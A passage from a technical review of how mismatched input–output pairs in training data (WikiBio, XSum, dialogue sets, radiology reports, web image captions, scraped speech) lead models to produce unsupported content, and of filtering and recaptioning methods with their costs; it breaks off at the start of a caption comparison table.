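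Mismatched targets also distort testing, because developers usually score a model by comparing its output with the same sort of text. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three alternatives to Dahlquist's sentence. One said he was a drummer in "the California band Grateful Dead", which is false, and another said he was a drummer from Seattle, Washington, which the table supports. The false sentence got a BLEU score of 0.79 out of 1 and the supported one got 0.73, because the false one shares more wording with the Wikipedia text.

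This can mislead developers when they choose between versions of a model. Across 13 versions of the best model, ROUGE, another score based on overlap with the reference, had a correlation of −0.59 with the workers' preferences. Dhingra and colleagues' alternative, PARENT, also gives credit for words in the table. In its simplest form, the credit for each phrase g in the output is:

credit(g) = P(g is in the reference) + P(g is not in the reference) × w(g)

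Here w(g) is the share of the phrase's words that appear in the table. PARENT also doesn't penalise a model for leaving out details that appear only in the reference. It scored the grounded sentence 0.84 and the false one 0.76, and its correlation with the workers' preferences across the 13 versions was 0.76. Filippova later used WikiBio to test control tags, which mark for the model how well each training pair matches.

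### News summaries

XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the article's opening sentence, and the input is the rest of the article. This split causes mismatches because a journalist who gives a full name or a date in the opening sentence may never repeat it.

Maynez and colleagues checked the journalists' sentences and four models' outputs for the same 500 articles. The table shows the share of summaries with unsupported content, divided into additions from outside the article (extrinsic) and misused material from the article itself (intrinsic). Some summaries contain both.

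| Writer of the summary | Any unsupported content | Additions from outside | Misused material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Transformer, pre-trained on other text | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |
| Model that can copy words from the article | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| Transformer, trained from scratch | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |

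The totals in the first column are very close, as we would expect if the models had learned the journalists' habit of adding facts. But this is only a correlation. To isolate the effect of the data, somebody would have to train the same models on a version of XSum without the additions and compare the results.

The last column is harder to explain as copying, because the models misused the article's own material more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to poor understanding of the document. The pre-trained Transformer also did somewhat better than the one trained from scratch, although both learned from the same XSum pairs.

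Most of the models' additions were also false, whereas Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. All four models use designs from 2017 to 2020 and learned to summarise from XSum alone, so we can't infer from their rates how often the general-purpose models people now use for summaries make things up.

### Conversations

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three collections of conversations in which one speaker has a short passage of information to draw on. Paid crowd workers wrote all three. They had little reason to stick to the passage, and they often ignored it, relied on their own knowledge or pretended to be someone else.

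Two linguists read 200 of the workers' responses from each collection and 200 responses from each of three models trained on that collection. The table shows how many responses contained something the passage did not support.

| Writer of the response | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
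| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models amplify hallucination, except for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. Each figure is based on 200 responses, so a gap of less than about nine percentage points could easily be chance. By that standard, GPT-2 amplified the fault on all three collections and DoHA did so on TopicalChat, but CTRL's small increases could be chance. The rate of unsupported content in the workers' own responses is also uncertain. Other raters who checked 4,000 responses from Wizard of Wikipedia found unsupported content in 74.4%, which would cut GPT-2's excess there from 19 points to 7.

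A model that matched its data exactly and sampled from all its probabilities would give unsupported responses at the same rate as the workers. GPT-2's higher rate may be partly due to the sampling method. At each step, the models chose only from the most likely words that together made up 60% of the probability, which favours common phrases. More than half of the workers' unsupported responses gave personal opinions, feelings or experiences, which people tend to put in similar words whatever the passage is about. Dziri and colleagues list the sampling method among several possible causes but did not test any of them.

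CTRL used control tags to favour responses that the passage supports. Few of its responses on Wizard of Wikipedia were unsupported, but 42% were grounded in the passage without fitting the conversation, compared with 8.5% of the workers' responses. Most of these CTRL responses copied large parts of the passage.

Much of this may not matter to users. A passage about a film doesn't support the reply "I love that film too", but people say such things in normal conversation. Ji and colleagues note that researchers tolerate more hallucination in conversation than in summaries, because a conversation should also be engaging.

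### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and describe the changes in their reports. A model trained on single X-rays paired with their reports isn't given the earlier scans. The radiologist could write "The heart is unchanged" after comparing both scans, but the single X-ray given to the model doesn't support that statement.

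*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched 226,759 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, for 18 words that often signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports. The true share of reports with comparisons is lower, because some of these words have other uses. For example, "emphysematous changes" describes damaged lungs, not a difference between two scans.

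The three report-writing systems shown as examples had learned to refer to earlier scans. One wrote that the outline of the heart was "stable" and another that the contours of the chest were "unchanged", though each had only the current X-ray. That X-ray may contain some evidence that earlier scans exist, because a patient with surgical wires or a catheter has probably had several, but it can't show what those scans looked like.

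Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons from the training reports. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train a small language model to mark each word to keep or remove. This reduced the number of comparison words in the whole collection by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. It also left some broken sentences, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." Deleting words also can't recover lost information. If a report says only that the heart's size is stable, an editor needs to know whether that size is normal to rewrite it without the comparison.

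They then retrained a report system on the edited collection and found far fewer references to earlier scans in its output, although they give no rate. This is weaker evidence about learning than it first appears, because the system retrieves the existing reports or sentences that best match an X-ray and does not write new ones. Removing references to earlier scans from the collection therefore removes them from what the system can output.

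Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, worked with a model that does write its own text. They first trained it on the original reports. They then had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 reports to remove comparisons, for example by changing "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". For each X-ray x, this gave them a preferred report y⁺ (the edited one) and a rejected report y⁻ (the original). Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model π to favour the first over the second, relative to a frozen copy π₀ of the model before this step:

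loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Because most lines are the same in both reports, the researchers also tried giving those lines half weight or none, to focus training on the comparisons.

DPO reduced the number of lines with invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, with little effect on clinical accuracy scores. This worked even though GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons from the training reports. A comparison that GPT-4 missed appears in both versions of the report, so its effects on the loss should largely cancel. Ordinary training on the edited reports, by contrast, would still teach the model to write the missed comparisons.

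Newer systems still have the problem. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) gives examples from MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, after training on radiology reports. The model described an "interval increase" in fluid around the lungs and the "unchanged position" of a catheter, although it had no earlier scan to compare. The paper also flags the word "new" but acknowledges that it might only mean a finding is acute, so these errors are hard to count by keyword.

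The model's other inputs can encourage the habit. *CCD* (2025) describes a case in which the clinical notes supplied with an X-ray mentioned earlier chest X-rays and a side view, but the model received only a single frontal image. Such notes suggest that the report should contain comparisons. Similarly, when the original report listed earlier scans, Banerjee and colleagues gave their model the list but not the scans.

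Researchers were still working on this in 2026. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) proposes adjusting the model's internal state while it writes. The paper measures the share of each report's tokens that belong to phrases such as "compared to" and "again seen". Developers could also give the model the earlier scan whenever one exists, which would make most of these pairs match again.

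Radiology reports also leave things out, because radiologists usually describe what is abnormal and skip most of what is normal. *ECHO* (2026) rewrote every training report to state a finding, or the absence of one, for each region of the chest. Errors fell, but *ECHO* also added a fix for endless repetition and credits the drop to the two changes together. The rewriting seems to assume that any region the radiologist did not mention is normal. Where that is wrong, it creates a new mismatched pair of image and report.

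### Other causes of invented objects

For image models, some experiments isolate the effect of bad pairs by adding wrong captions or answers to the training data. Gou and colleagues, for example, made a modern model much worse at recognising which objects were present by doing this. Such experiments show that bad pairs can cause errors, but not that they cause most of the errors in models trained on ordinary data. There must be other causes, because Rohrbach and colleagues' captioning models still invented objects even though their training data contained hardly any bad pairs.

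One candidate is the language model inside the system. Most current image models have an encoder that turns the picture into vectors, and a language model that learned from text beforehand and now reads those vectors. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that training makes the image vectors too much like text vectors, so that common patterns in language drown out details of the picture. They found the main directions k₁, k₂, … along which the vectors of training captions vary, then removed the first few from each image vector v, where m is the average text vector:

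v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

They did this while the model was in use, without any retraining.

| Model | Descriptions with an absent object, before and after | Share of present objects mentioned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% → 29.8% | 67.1% → 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.8% → 45.6% | 77.9% → 75.1% |

The change helped both models without altering their training data, so how a model combines text and image does seem to matter. But about 85% of the faulty descriptions remained. LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, which may account for part of its improvement. Because the directions came from the training captions, the result doesn't separate the language model's own habits from those it learned from image data.

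These rates are higher than those from 2018, but this doesn't mean that models have become worse. Researchers now usually ask for long descriptions, as *Not Blind but Silenced* does, and longer text raises this rate. Of the objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned, 10.4% were absent from the image, which is within the range of about 5% to 13% for the 2018 captioners. Both models in the table are small and open, so the strongest current models may well do better.

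Another cause is that some objects often appear together. Saini and colleagues picked out images that showed a common object, such as a dining table, without the people, cups and bottles that usually go with it. The unaltered model often named the missing objects anyway. Removing the text directions cut these errors by more than half on average, a much larger reduction than for descriptions in general. Rohrbach and colleagues found a related effect in 2018, when one captioning model's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on combinations of objects that were not in the training captions.

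This kind of error comes from the training data, but it can occur even when every caption is accurate. Suppose that 90% of the pictures with a dining table also contain a chair. If the model can't distinguish a chair from some other dark shape beside the table, it minimises log loss by assigning a probability close to 90% to a chair. It will then usually mention a chair, including in the 10% of such pictures that have none. If the shape were clear, how often chairs and tables appear together would hardly affect the caption.

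A weak image encoder could cause hallucination by forcing the model to rely on what usually appears together. Rohrbach and colleagues' experiment with reduced image features supports this for older captioners. Saini and colleagues studied current models by training a simple classifier to detect 80 types of object from the image vectors inside the language model. The classifier did better at every layer after they removed the text directions, so some of the information the model failed to use had got through the encoder. The encoder is therefore unlikely to explain all of the errors, but this result doesn't show how many a better one would prevent. Researchers could find out by training several models with different encoders but the same language model and image–text pairs.

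## How can mismatched pairs be found, and what does discarding them cost?

The most common remedy is filtering, which means discarding the worst-looking pairs before training. People can't read a billion pairs, so a program judges each one by a fixed rule or by an alignment score with a cut-off. A stricter cut-off removes more mismatched pairs but also more good ones, often of a particular kind.

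### Rules that look only at the text

The rules that take the least computation don't use the input. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, trained ALIGN, a model that matches images with texts, on 1.8 billion web images and their alt text. They dropped alt text shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080", "alt_img" and "cristina". They also dropped texts of fewer than three or more than twenty words, and texts containing very rare strings, such as the codes in image addresses.

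The ten-image rule removes repeated boilerplate, the mismatched text most likely to become the top output of a model that writes text. But it catches only exact copies. A random sample of ALIGN's pairs includes a text beginning "thumbnail for version as of 21", which probably survived because each copy gives a different time. The rule would also discard correct subtitles such as "yes" and "thank you", which fit thousands of clips.

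Language identification is another check that takes little compute. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*, tested it on a raw German–English web crawl with a billion English words, training each translator on a 100-million-word selection. A translator trained on a random selection scored 16.2 BLEU on a 2016 test set and left some sentences untranslated. The language check removed nearly 70% of the pairs, keeping only those with German on one side and English on the other. A translator trained on a random selection from the remaining pairs scored 26.6, and the untranslated sentences disappeared from the output. This fits Khayrallah and Koehn's finding that untranslated targets do far more harm than other noise.

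Ngo and colleagues filtered speech data by looking for signs that a transcript came from an older speech recogniser. They applied each filter to 2 million hours of English audio, trained their smallest model, with 39 million parameters, on what remained, and averaged its word error rate over 14 test sets.

| Transcripts removed | Hours left (millions) | Share left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
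| None | 2.01 | 100% | 37.2% |
| Mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 1.37 | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| Any with repeated lines | 1.21 | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| Repeated lines or mostly capitals | 1.14 | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines, mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 0.94 | 47.0% | 22.6% |
| Any too different from a machine transcript | 0.91 | 45.2% | 20.7% |

The repeated-lines rule only compares each line with the one before it, yet it did nearly as well as the last filter, which uses the audio. This may be because one file with repeated lines can produce many mismatched clips. Removing lower-case transcripts as well discarded another 200,000 hours and made the model slightly worse. Filtering helped models of every size, but it especially helped this one, the smallest, so larger models may gain less than the table suggests.

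### Checking a transcript against a recogniser

The last filter in the table measures the word error rate (WER) between the scraped transcript and a speech recogniser's output. Ngo and colleagues removed whole transcripts with a WER above 50% and individual segments with a WER above 70%. The segment check matters because a few wrong words at the end of a long film hardly change the WER for the whole transcript.

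Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, used the same idea on 90,000 hours of Japanese internet speech (72 million samples). They trained a recogniser on all of it and had the recogniser transcribe the same data. They then discarded samples with a character error rate above a cut-off and continued training on the rest.

One scraped transcript, in English translation, was "but where the knee bends". The clip began partway through "where", and the recogniser wrote "are the knee bends". Turning the first text into the second takes six deletions and one substitution. The scraped transcript has 24 characters, counting spaces, so the error rate for the English version is:

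CER = 7 / 24 = 29%

The rate for the original Japanese was 25.0%. In another sample, the scraped transcript correctly had "sardine" but the recogniser output "starting", for a rate of 11.5%. A cut-off of 20% therefore removes the bad transcript and keeps the good one, while 10% removes both and 30% keeps both.

In the whole collection, a quarter of the samples had a rate of 2.9% or less, and over 3 million had a rate of 100% or more. The best cut-off was between 20% and 40%, depending on the test set, and lowered the error rate by up to 6.4% in relative terms, for example from 10% to about 9.4%. Cut-offs of 10% or below gave little improvement, although they left the cleanest transcripts. Matsuura and Mimura attribute this to a loss of variety, since a strict cut-off also removes correct transcripts of speech that is hard to recognise.

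Agreement with a recogniser is only useful if the recogniser doesn't make the same mistakes as the data. Suppose a silent clip has a translator's credit as its transcript. If the recogniser writes nothing, the character error rate is 100% and the filter discards the pair. If the recogniser has learned to write that credit over silence, the rate is 0% and the filter keeps the pair. Matsuura and Mimura used a CTC model, which is less prone to writing text over silence, and argued that a model could hardly memorise the errors in so much data. That is a safer assumption for one-off errors than for a credit that appears thousands of times. Filtering also can't add silent clips with blank transcripts if the collection has too few.

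### Scores for translations and tables

To score a translation, a program can take the cosine between the two sentences' vectors, which is near 1 for similar meanings. Junczys-Dowmunt proposed dual cross-entropy instead. It uses two translation models trained on clean pairs, A from German to English and B from English to German. Each model measures how surprising one sentence is given the other, averaged over its words:

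H_A(y | x) = −(1 / |y|) log P_A(y | x)

The score adds the difference between the two surprises to their average, and a final step turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

score = |H_A(y | x) − H_B(x | y)| + ½ × [H_A(y | x) + H_B(x | y)]

quality = exp(−score)

The figures in this table are invented, but they show what each part does.

| German sentence and English target | H_A | H_B | Score | Quality |
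|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Unrelated sentence | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.007 |
| Long, detailed sentence with "Thank you" | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.0003 |

The average catches the unrelated sentence. The difference helps catch the stock phrase, which is easy to predict from almost anything but doesn't help predict the detailed German sentence.

Combined with the language check, this filter raised the 2016 test score from 26.6 to 35.1 BLEU, more than the 33.9 from a standard set of cleaner pairs. Cosine similarity reached 34.5. Dropping the difference from the formula lowered the score by 1.3 points, and dropping the average lowered it by 3.4. Without the language check, the score fell to 15.4, below that of a random selection. Junczys-Dowmunt attributes this to the two models scoring a sentence and its untranslated copy as a perfect match.

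Averaging over words also hides small errors. If one wrong year in a 25-word sentence adds 5 to the total surprise in each direction, both averages rise by only 0.2, and the quality score falls by 18%. A clumsy but accurate translation could easily score lower. Like other translation filters, dual cross-entropy also needs clean pairs to start with. *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* describes one such filter, Zipporah, which learns to separate clean pairs from artificially damaged ones.

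When the input is a table of facts, a program can simply count the words in the target that the table lacks. Filippova used this score, where 0 means that every word of the target is in the table:

1 − (words found in both) / (words in the target)

Scoring a sentence by its word overlap with the table treats inferences as errors. A sentence calling Ozren Nedoklan a footballer and manager scored badly because his table has no field for occupation, although it lists his clubs and his years as a manager. Filippova's alternative compares a model given the table with one given only the earlier words of the sentence. It counts a word as unsupported if the model with the table predicted a different word and the other model gave the actual word a higher probability than the model with the table did. On this score, the Nedoklan sentence had no unsupported words.

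### CLIP similarity

Images need a model that can compare a picture with a text. CLIP and ALIGN each have one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a text. During training, the model receives a batch of N pairs and learns to give each image a higher cosine with its own text than with the others. With s_ij for the cosine between image i and text j, and τ for a scaling constant, the loss for image i is:

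−log [exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)]

CLIP is trained to give matching images and texts a higher cosine similarity than mismatched ones, so the cosine can serve as an alignment score. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped every web pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples, and kept 413 million pairs. Cut-offs don't transfer between versions of CLIP, because each version produces a different range of scores. For example, the cut-off that keeps the highest-scoring 30% of one large collection is 0.281 for a smaller version of CLIP and 0.243 for a larger one.

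That collection comes from *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a controlled comparison of filters on up to 12.8 billion web pairs. The researchers trained a new CLIP model on the pairs each filter kept and tested it on 38 tasks, including ImageNet, a standard test in which the model chooses the right label for a photograph. Every model saw 12.8 billion examples in total, so those trained on smaller datasets saw the same pairs several times.

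| Pairs kept | Number (billions) | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| English text with CLIP similarity above 0.28 | 1.3 | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Top 30%, if the image also resembles ImageNet photographs | 1.4 | 79.2% | 66.3% |

Filtering clearly helped. Random selections never beat the full collection, so the gains came from which pairs the filters removed, not from the smaller size. The last filter selects images that look like those in ImageNet, one of the tests, so removing mismatched pairs does not fully explain its ImageNet result.

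Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it filters data. One model that was 30% less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet selected equally good training data. The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. They trained filters on 10 million carefully selected pairs, then replaced more and more of these with raw web pairs. The filters' accuracy declined gradually, but the datasets they selected became much worse as soon as the mix included a small share of raw pairs. This may be because a filter trained on mismatched pairs learns to score similar mismatches as matches.

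The researchers trained their best filter on 357 million pairs with captions that people had verified. A model trained on the top 15% of the 12.8 billion pairs, as ranked by this filter, reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.2 points above the best result in the table. Part of this gain is specific to ImageNet, because the researchers also fine-tuned the filter on ImageNet's training images. In a smaller experiment, fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points but the average across 38 tasks by only 1 point.

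### What the detectors miss

CLIP is trained only to score an image's own text higher than the other texts in the batch. For a photo of a plate of broccoli, "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" will outscore captions about trains and dogs whether or not the photo shows a fork. CLIP similarity should therefore be much better for detecting text that belongs to another image than for detecting one unsupported detail.

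Web pairs whose text is only a name or boilerplate can also pass a filter. *The Devil is in the Details* gives examples, including "Tony Perry" and "Steam user avatar image", that score about 0.27 on CLIP similarity computed after mirroring the image. A separate matching model, from BLIP, scores both close to zero.

CLIP also gives higher scores to images that contain the caption as printed text. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined 500 pairs that had passed LAION's filter. In about 40%, the image contained writing that matched the caption, and in 20.7% the writing was the only thing that matched, as on many book covers. In another 3.7%, the image and caption were unrelated, typically because of a missing image link.

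Their remedy is to find the writing in each image, paint over it with the surrounding colour, and recalculate the CLIP similarity. They then keep the higher-scoring half of the pairs and train on the original images. On 64 million LAION pairs, this filtering raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%, while keeping the top half by ordinary CLIP similarity lowered it to 25.7%. However, a book cover captioned with its title is a well-matched pair for a captioner that can read the cover, so whether to remove it depends on what the model is for. If the captioner shrinks the image until the title is illegible, the pair becomes mismatched despite its high alignment score.

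*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda et al., 2026) measured how well detectors find subtler errors. Human annotators checked about 104,000 sentences from image descriptions by a range of models and found errors in 16,800. Other models then scored how well each sentence matched its image. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%.

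| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| TripletCLIP, a CLIP model trained on finer distinctions | 52.0% |
| BLIP | 52.6% |
| Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.8% |

The two matching models were barely better than guessing, which suggests that a CLIP filter leaves many added details in place. The matching models may still be useful on scraped data, because alt text often has nothing to do with its image, whereas most of these sentences were nearly right. The large models had particular trouble with wrong numbers of objects and wrong directions, such as which way something faces.

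Detectors also miss errors made by their own model. The 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 averaged only 7 points below GPT-5, but on its own descriptions it scored 59.9% against GPT-5's 78.4%. A speech recogniser that has learned to output a credit would miss that error in the same way. Saito and colleagues also measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence when they paired the sentence with a random image. Incorrect sentences tended to be more probable than correct ones, so a detector that relies on its language prior will favour the errors it should find.

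Even an imperfect detector can produce clean data if it discards enough. Llama 4's AUROC on GPT-4o's sentences was only 67.8%, but among the 20% of sentences it scored highest, 5.0% of those written by GPT-4o contained errors. The detectors gave higher scores to opening sentences, which usually describe the picture in general terms, so a strict cut-off may favour vague descriptions over detailed ones.

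### Do filters reduce ungrounded output?

Most filtering experiments measured accuracy and did not count ungrounded output. The models that Gadre, Fang, Maini and their colleagues trained match images with texts and do not generate text, so they can't hallucinate in the sense used here. Junczys-Dowmunt reports BLEU scores, along with the remark about untranslated sentences.

The speech experiments report only error rates on recordings of speech, which would hardly register a credit written over silence.

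Saito and colleagues counted unsupported sentences, but their 5.0% figure describes the filtered training text, not the output of a model trained on it. Filippova came closest to measuring unsupported output. She trained a model on the cleanest 20% of WikiBio's biographies and scored its output with PARENT, which separately measures precision (how much of the output has support) and recall (how much of the expected content it includes).

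| Training data | Precision | Recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WikiBio | 75.9 | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Cleanest 20% by word overlap | 76.3 | 37.7 | 31.9 |

Discarding 80% of the data made the output hardly more grounded and clearly less informative. The model may have had too few examples to learn to read the tables well, which would make it rely more on its language prior. Selecting by word overlap may also have favoured short sentences. Filippova did not have people rate this model's output. Separating the effect of having less data from the effect of selecting it by word overlap would require a model trained on a random 20%.

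Kang and colleagues found a similar trade-off for image captions. They tried CLIP cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.35 on CC3M, whose alt text had already been partly cleaned. Captions were best at 0.3, which raised the CIDEr score from 47.6 to 54.7, and worse at 0.35, which left almost no data. The CIDEr gain doesn't show how many invented objects the filter prevented. The researchers also show informative captions that the 0.3 cut-off discarded.

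### Who and what the filter removes

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, found that CLIP filtering changes what the data contains, whereas removing good pairs at random would only make the dataset smaller. They applied the 30% cut-off to 12.8 million of the DataComp pairs and compared the data before and after filtering.

English made up 35.5% of the texts in a sample, and 48% of the English texts passed the CLIP filter. Since only 30% of all pairs pass, English would make up about 57% of the filtered data. OpenAI trained CLIP on English, so the other texts may pass less often because CLIP handles them poorly, not because they match their images less. Texts with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than texts with other identity words.

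Hong and colleagues also used face-recognition software to label about 11,000 images that each showed one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Such labels are error-prone, and the researchers acknowledge that some groups' images may come from websites with better alt text. A difference in pass rates therefore doesn't prove that CLIP scored the pairs wrongly, but a model trained on the filtered data still gets fewer examples of some groups.

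In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how narrower data selection affects the trained model. Their filter kept only pairs with English text and applied no CLIP cut-off. They compared models trained on 10 billion examples from the filtered data with models trained on the same number from worldwide data, with all the text translated into English.

| Test | English-only data | Worldwide data, translated |
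|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for an MSCOCO photograph | 59.3% | 54.0% |

An English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. Its accuracy on household objects was 29.9% for the poorest homes and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points that the worldwide data narrowed to 27.4. Pouget and colleagues' models don't write text, but a captioner that makes the same mistake will name the wrong city. The filter would then have caused an ungrounded statement by removing the examples that could have prevented it.

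This loss does not show up on standard tests. The English-only models did better on ImageNet and MSCOCO, whose photographs come mostly from Western countries, so a developer who chose a filter by those scores would choose the one that keeps only English pairs. Pouget and colleagues found that models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs could match the English-only models on those tests while keeping much of the worldwide data's advantage elsewhere.

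### Can scale make up for the noise?

Jia and colleagues argued that developers could avoid most of this filtering by collecting more data. They filtered ALIGN's pairs with only simple rules, and wrote that the size of the collection "can make up for its noise". Given a caption and 1,000 photographs, ALIGN picked the right photograph 75.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for CLIP, whose builders had collected their data more selectively.

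Later results weaken the argument even for models like ALIGN. In the DataComp comparison, keeping only the top 30% of pairs still improved ImageNet results by 4 points at 12.8 billion pairs, compared with 12 points at a tenth of that size. The larger experiment also used a larger model and more training. Scale therefore seems to make up for only some of the noise.

The argument is much weaker for models that write text. A matching model only ranks the texts it is given. It may have learned a poor vector for "thumbnail for version as of 21", but this does no harm unless that text is among the candidates. A captioner generates its own text, so it can output any text it has learned. Adding more data of the same kind also leaves the share of mismatched pairs unchanged, and a model trained on more data will reproduce that share more closely.

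Kang and colleagues tested captioners on random samples of 3 million to 125 million web pairs. As the samples grew, the captions soon stopped improving without a filter but continued to improve with a CLIP cut-off of 0.3, so filtering became more useful with scale.

Kang and colleagues also list a CIDEr score of 32.2 for SimVLM, a captioner with 1.4 billion parameters trained on ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs. Their own much smaller captioner scored 47.6 after training on CC3M without a CLIP filter. The two models differ in design, and CC3M's cleaned captions are closer in style to those in the test, so this comparison is only weak evidence against relying on scale. Before training ALIGN, Jia and colleagues also removed alt text shared by more than ten images, so we can learn little about repeated boilerplate from ALIGN's success.

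## Does replacing scraped text with machine-written text solve the problem?

Filtering discards a photograph or recording even when the problem is only in its text. Developers can instead keep the photograph or recording and have a model write new text for it. This should remove most unrelated text and boilerplate, but the new texts contain errors too. Some accurate texts also mention details that the model training on them cannot detect.

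### Writing a new caption and checking both

In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) combined rewriting with filtering. They trained a model on web images with alt text and on a smaller set of human captions, then fine-tuned two copies of it on MSCOCO. One copy, the captioner, learned to write captions, and the other, the filter, learned to classify whether a text matches an image. The captioner wrote one new caption for each web image, and the filter checked that caption and the alt text separately, so an image could keep both texts, one or neither. Li and colleagues then trained a new model on the pairs that passed and the human captions.

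They compared models by their CIDEr scores on a set of photographs called NoCaps.

| Training images | Web texts | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Original | 102.2 | – |
| 14 million | Rewritten and filtered | 105.1 | – |
| 129 million | Original | 105.4 | 112.5 |
| 129 million | Rewritten and filtered by smaller models | 106.3 | – |
| 129 million | Rewritten and filtered by larger models | 109.6 | 113.2 |

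With 14 million images, the filter alone gave a CIDEr score of 102.7 and the captioner alone gave 103.4. Using both gave a higher score than either. Rewriting the texts for 14 million images helped almost as much as adding another 115 million images with their original text. But the larger model gained only 0.7 points, and CIDEr scores don't show whether the captions became better grounded.

The captions with more errors trained the better model. When the captioner used beam search, the filter rejected 19% of its captions and the final model scored 103.5. When it sampled from the more likely words, the filter rejected 25%, but the final model scored 105.1. Li and colleagues suggest that sampled captions are more varied and so give the model more to learn, whereas beam search tends to repeat what is common in the data.

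A filter is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the captioner. When the two shared weights, the filter rejected only 8% of the captions, and the final score fell from 105.1 to 103.5. The filter probably missed more errors, rather than the captions having improved. Llama 4 was similarly poor at finding errors in its own image descriptions in tests by Saito and colleagues. In the same tests, BLIP's matching model did hardly better than guessing on subtle errors. We therefore expect this filter to remove a caption about the wrong subject but miss a fork added to an otherwise accurate one.

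### What the new captions leave out

Alt text often contains information that a captioner cannot supply. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the alt text places the scene in front of a house door in Reichenfels, Austria, while the new caption is "a potted plant sitting on top of a pile of rocks". In another, the alt text includes a castle's date, 1180, and the fact that it replaced an older wooden one, while the new caption is "a large building with a lot of windows on it".

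Most of what disappeared was ungrounded, since a photograph can't show that a castle dates from 1180. But the word "castle" disappeared too, and the photograph may well have supported it. A model trained only on captions like these has fewer chances to learn uncommon words and place names. It may only ever write "a tall tower", which makes it less likely to mistake Iran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower, as Pouget and colleagues' English-only model did, but also less likely to name either tower correctly. Li and colleagues reduced this loss by keeping alt text that passed the filter.

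Developers have since moved to much longer captions. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, trace the change to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, whose developers trained it on detailed machine-written captions, typically of more than a hundred words. Developers also trained the PixArt and Stable Diffusion 3 image generators on machine-written captions. Developers of models that write about images use such captions too, and the public collection ShareGPT4V is now a common source.

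### Do machine-written captions contain fewer errors?

Yu and colleagues compared original web captions with new ones for 400,000 images from two collections. For a sample of 1,000 images, they had GPT-4o list the objects each caption mentioned and then judge three times whether each object was in the picture.

| Source of the caption | Average words | Objects mentioned | Share of objects absent |
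|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% |
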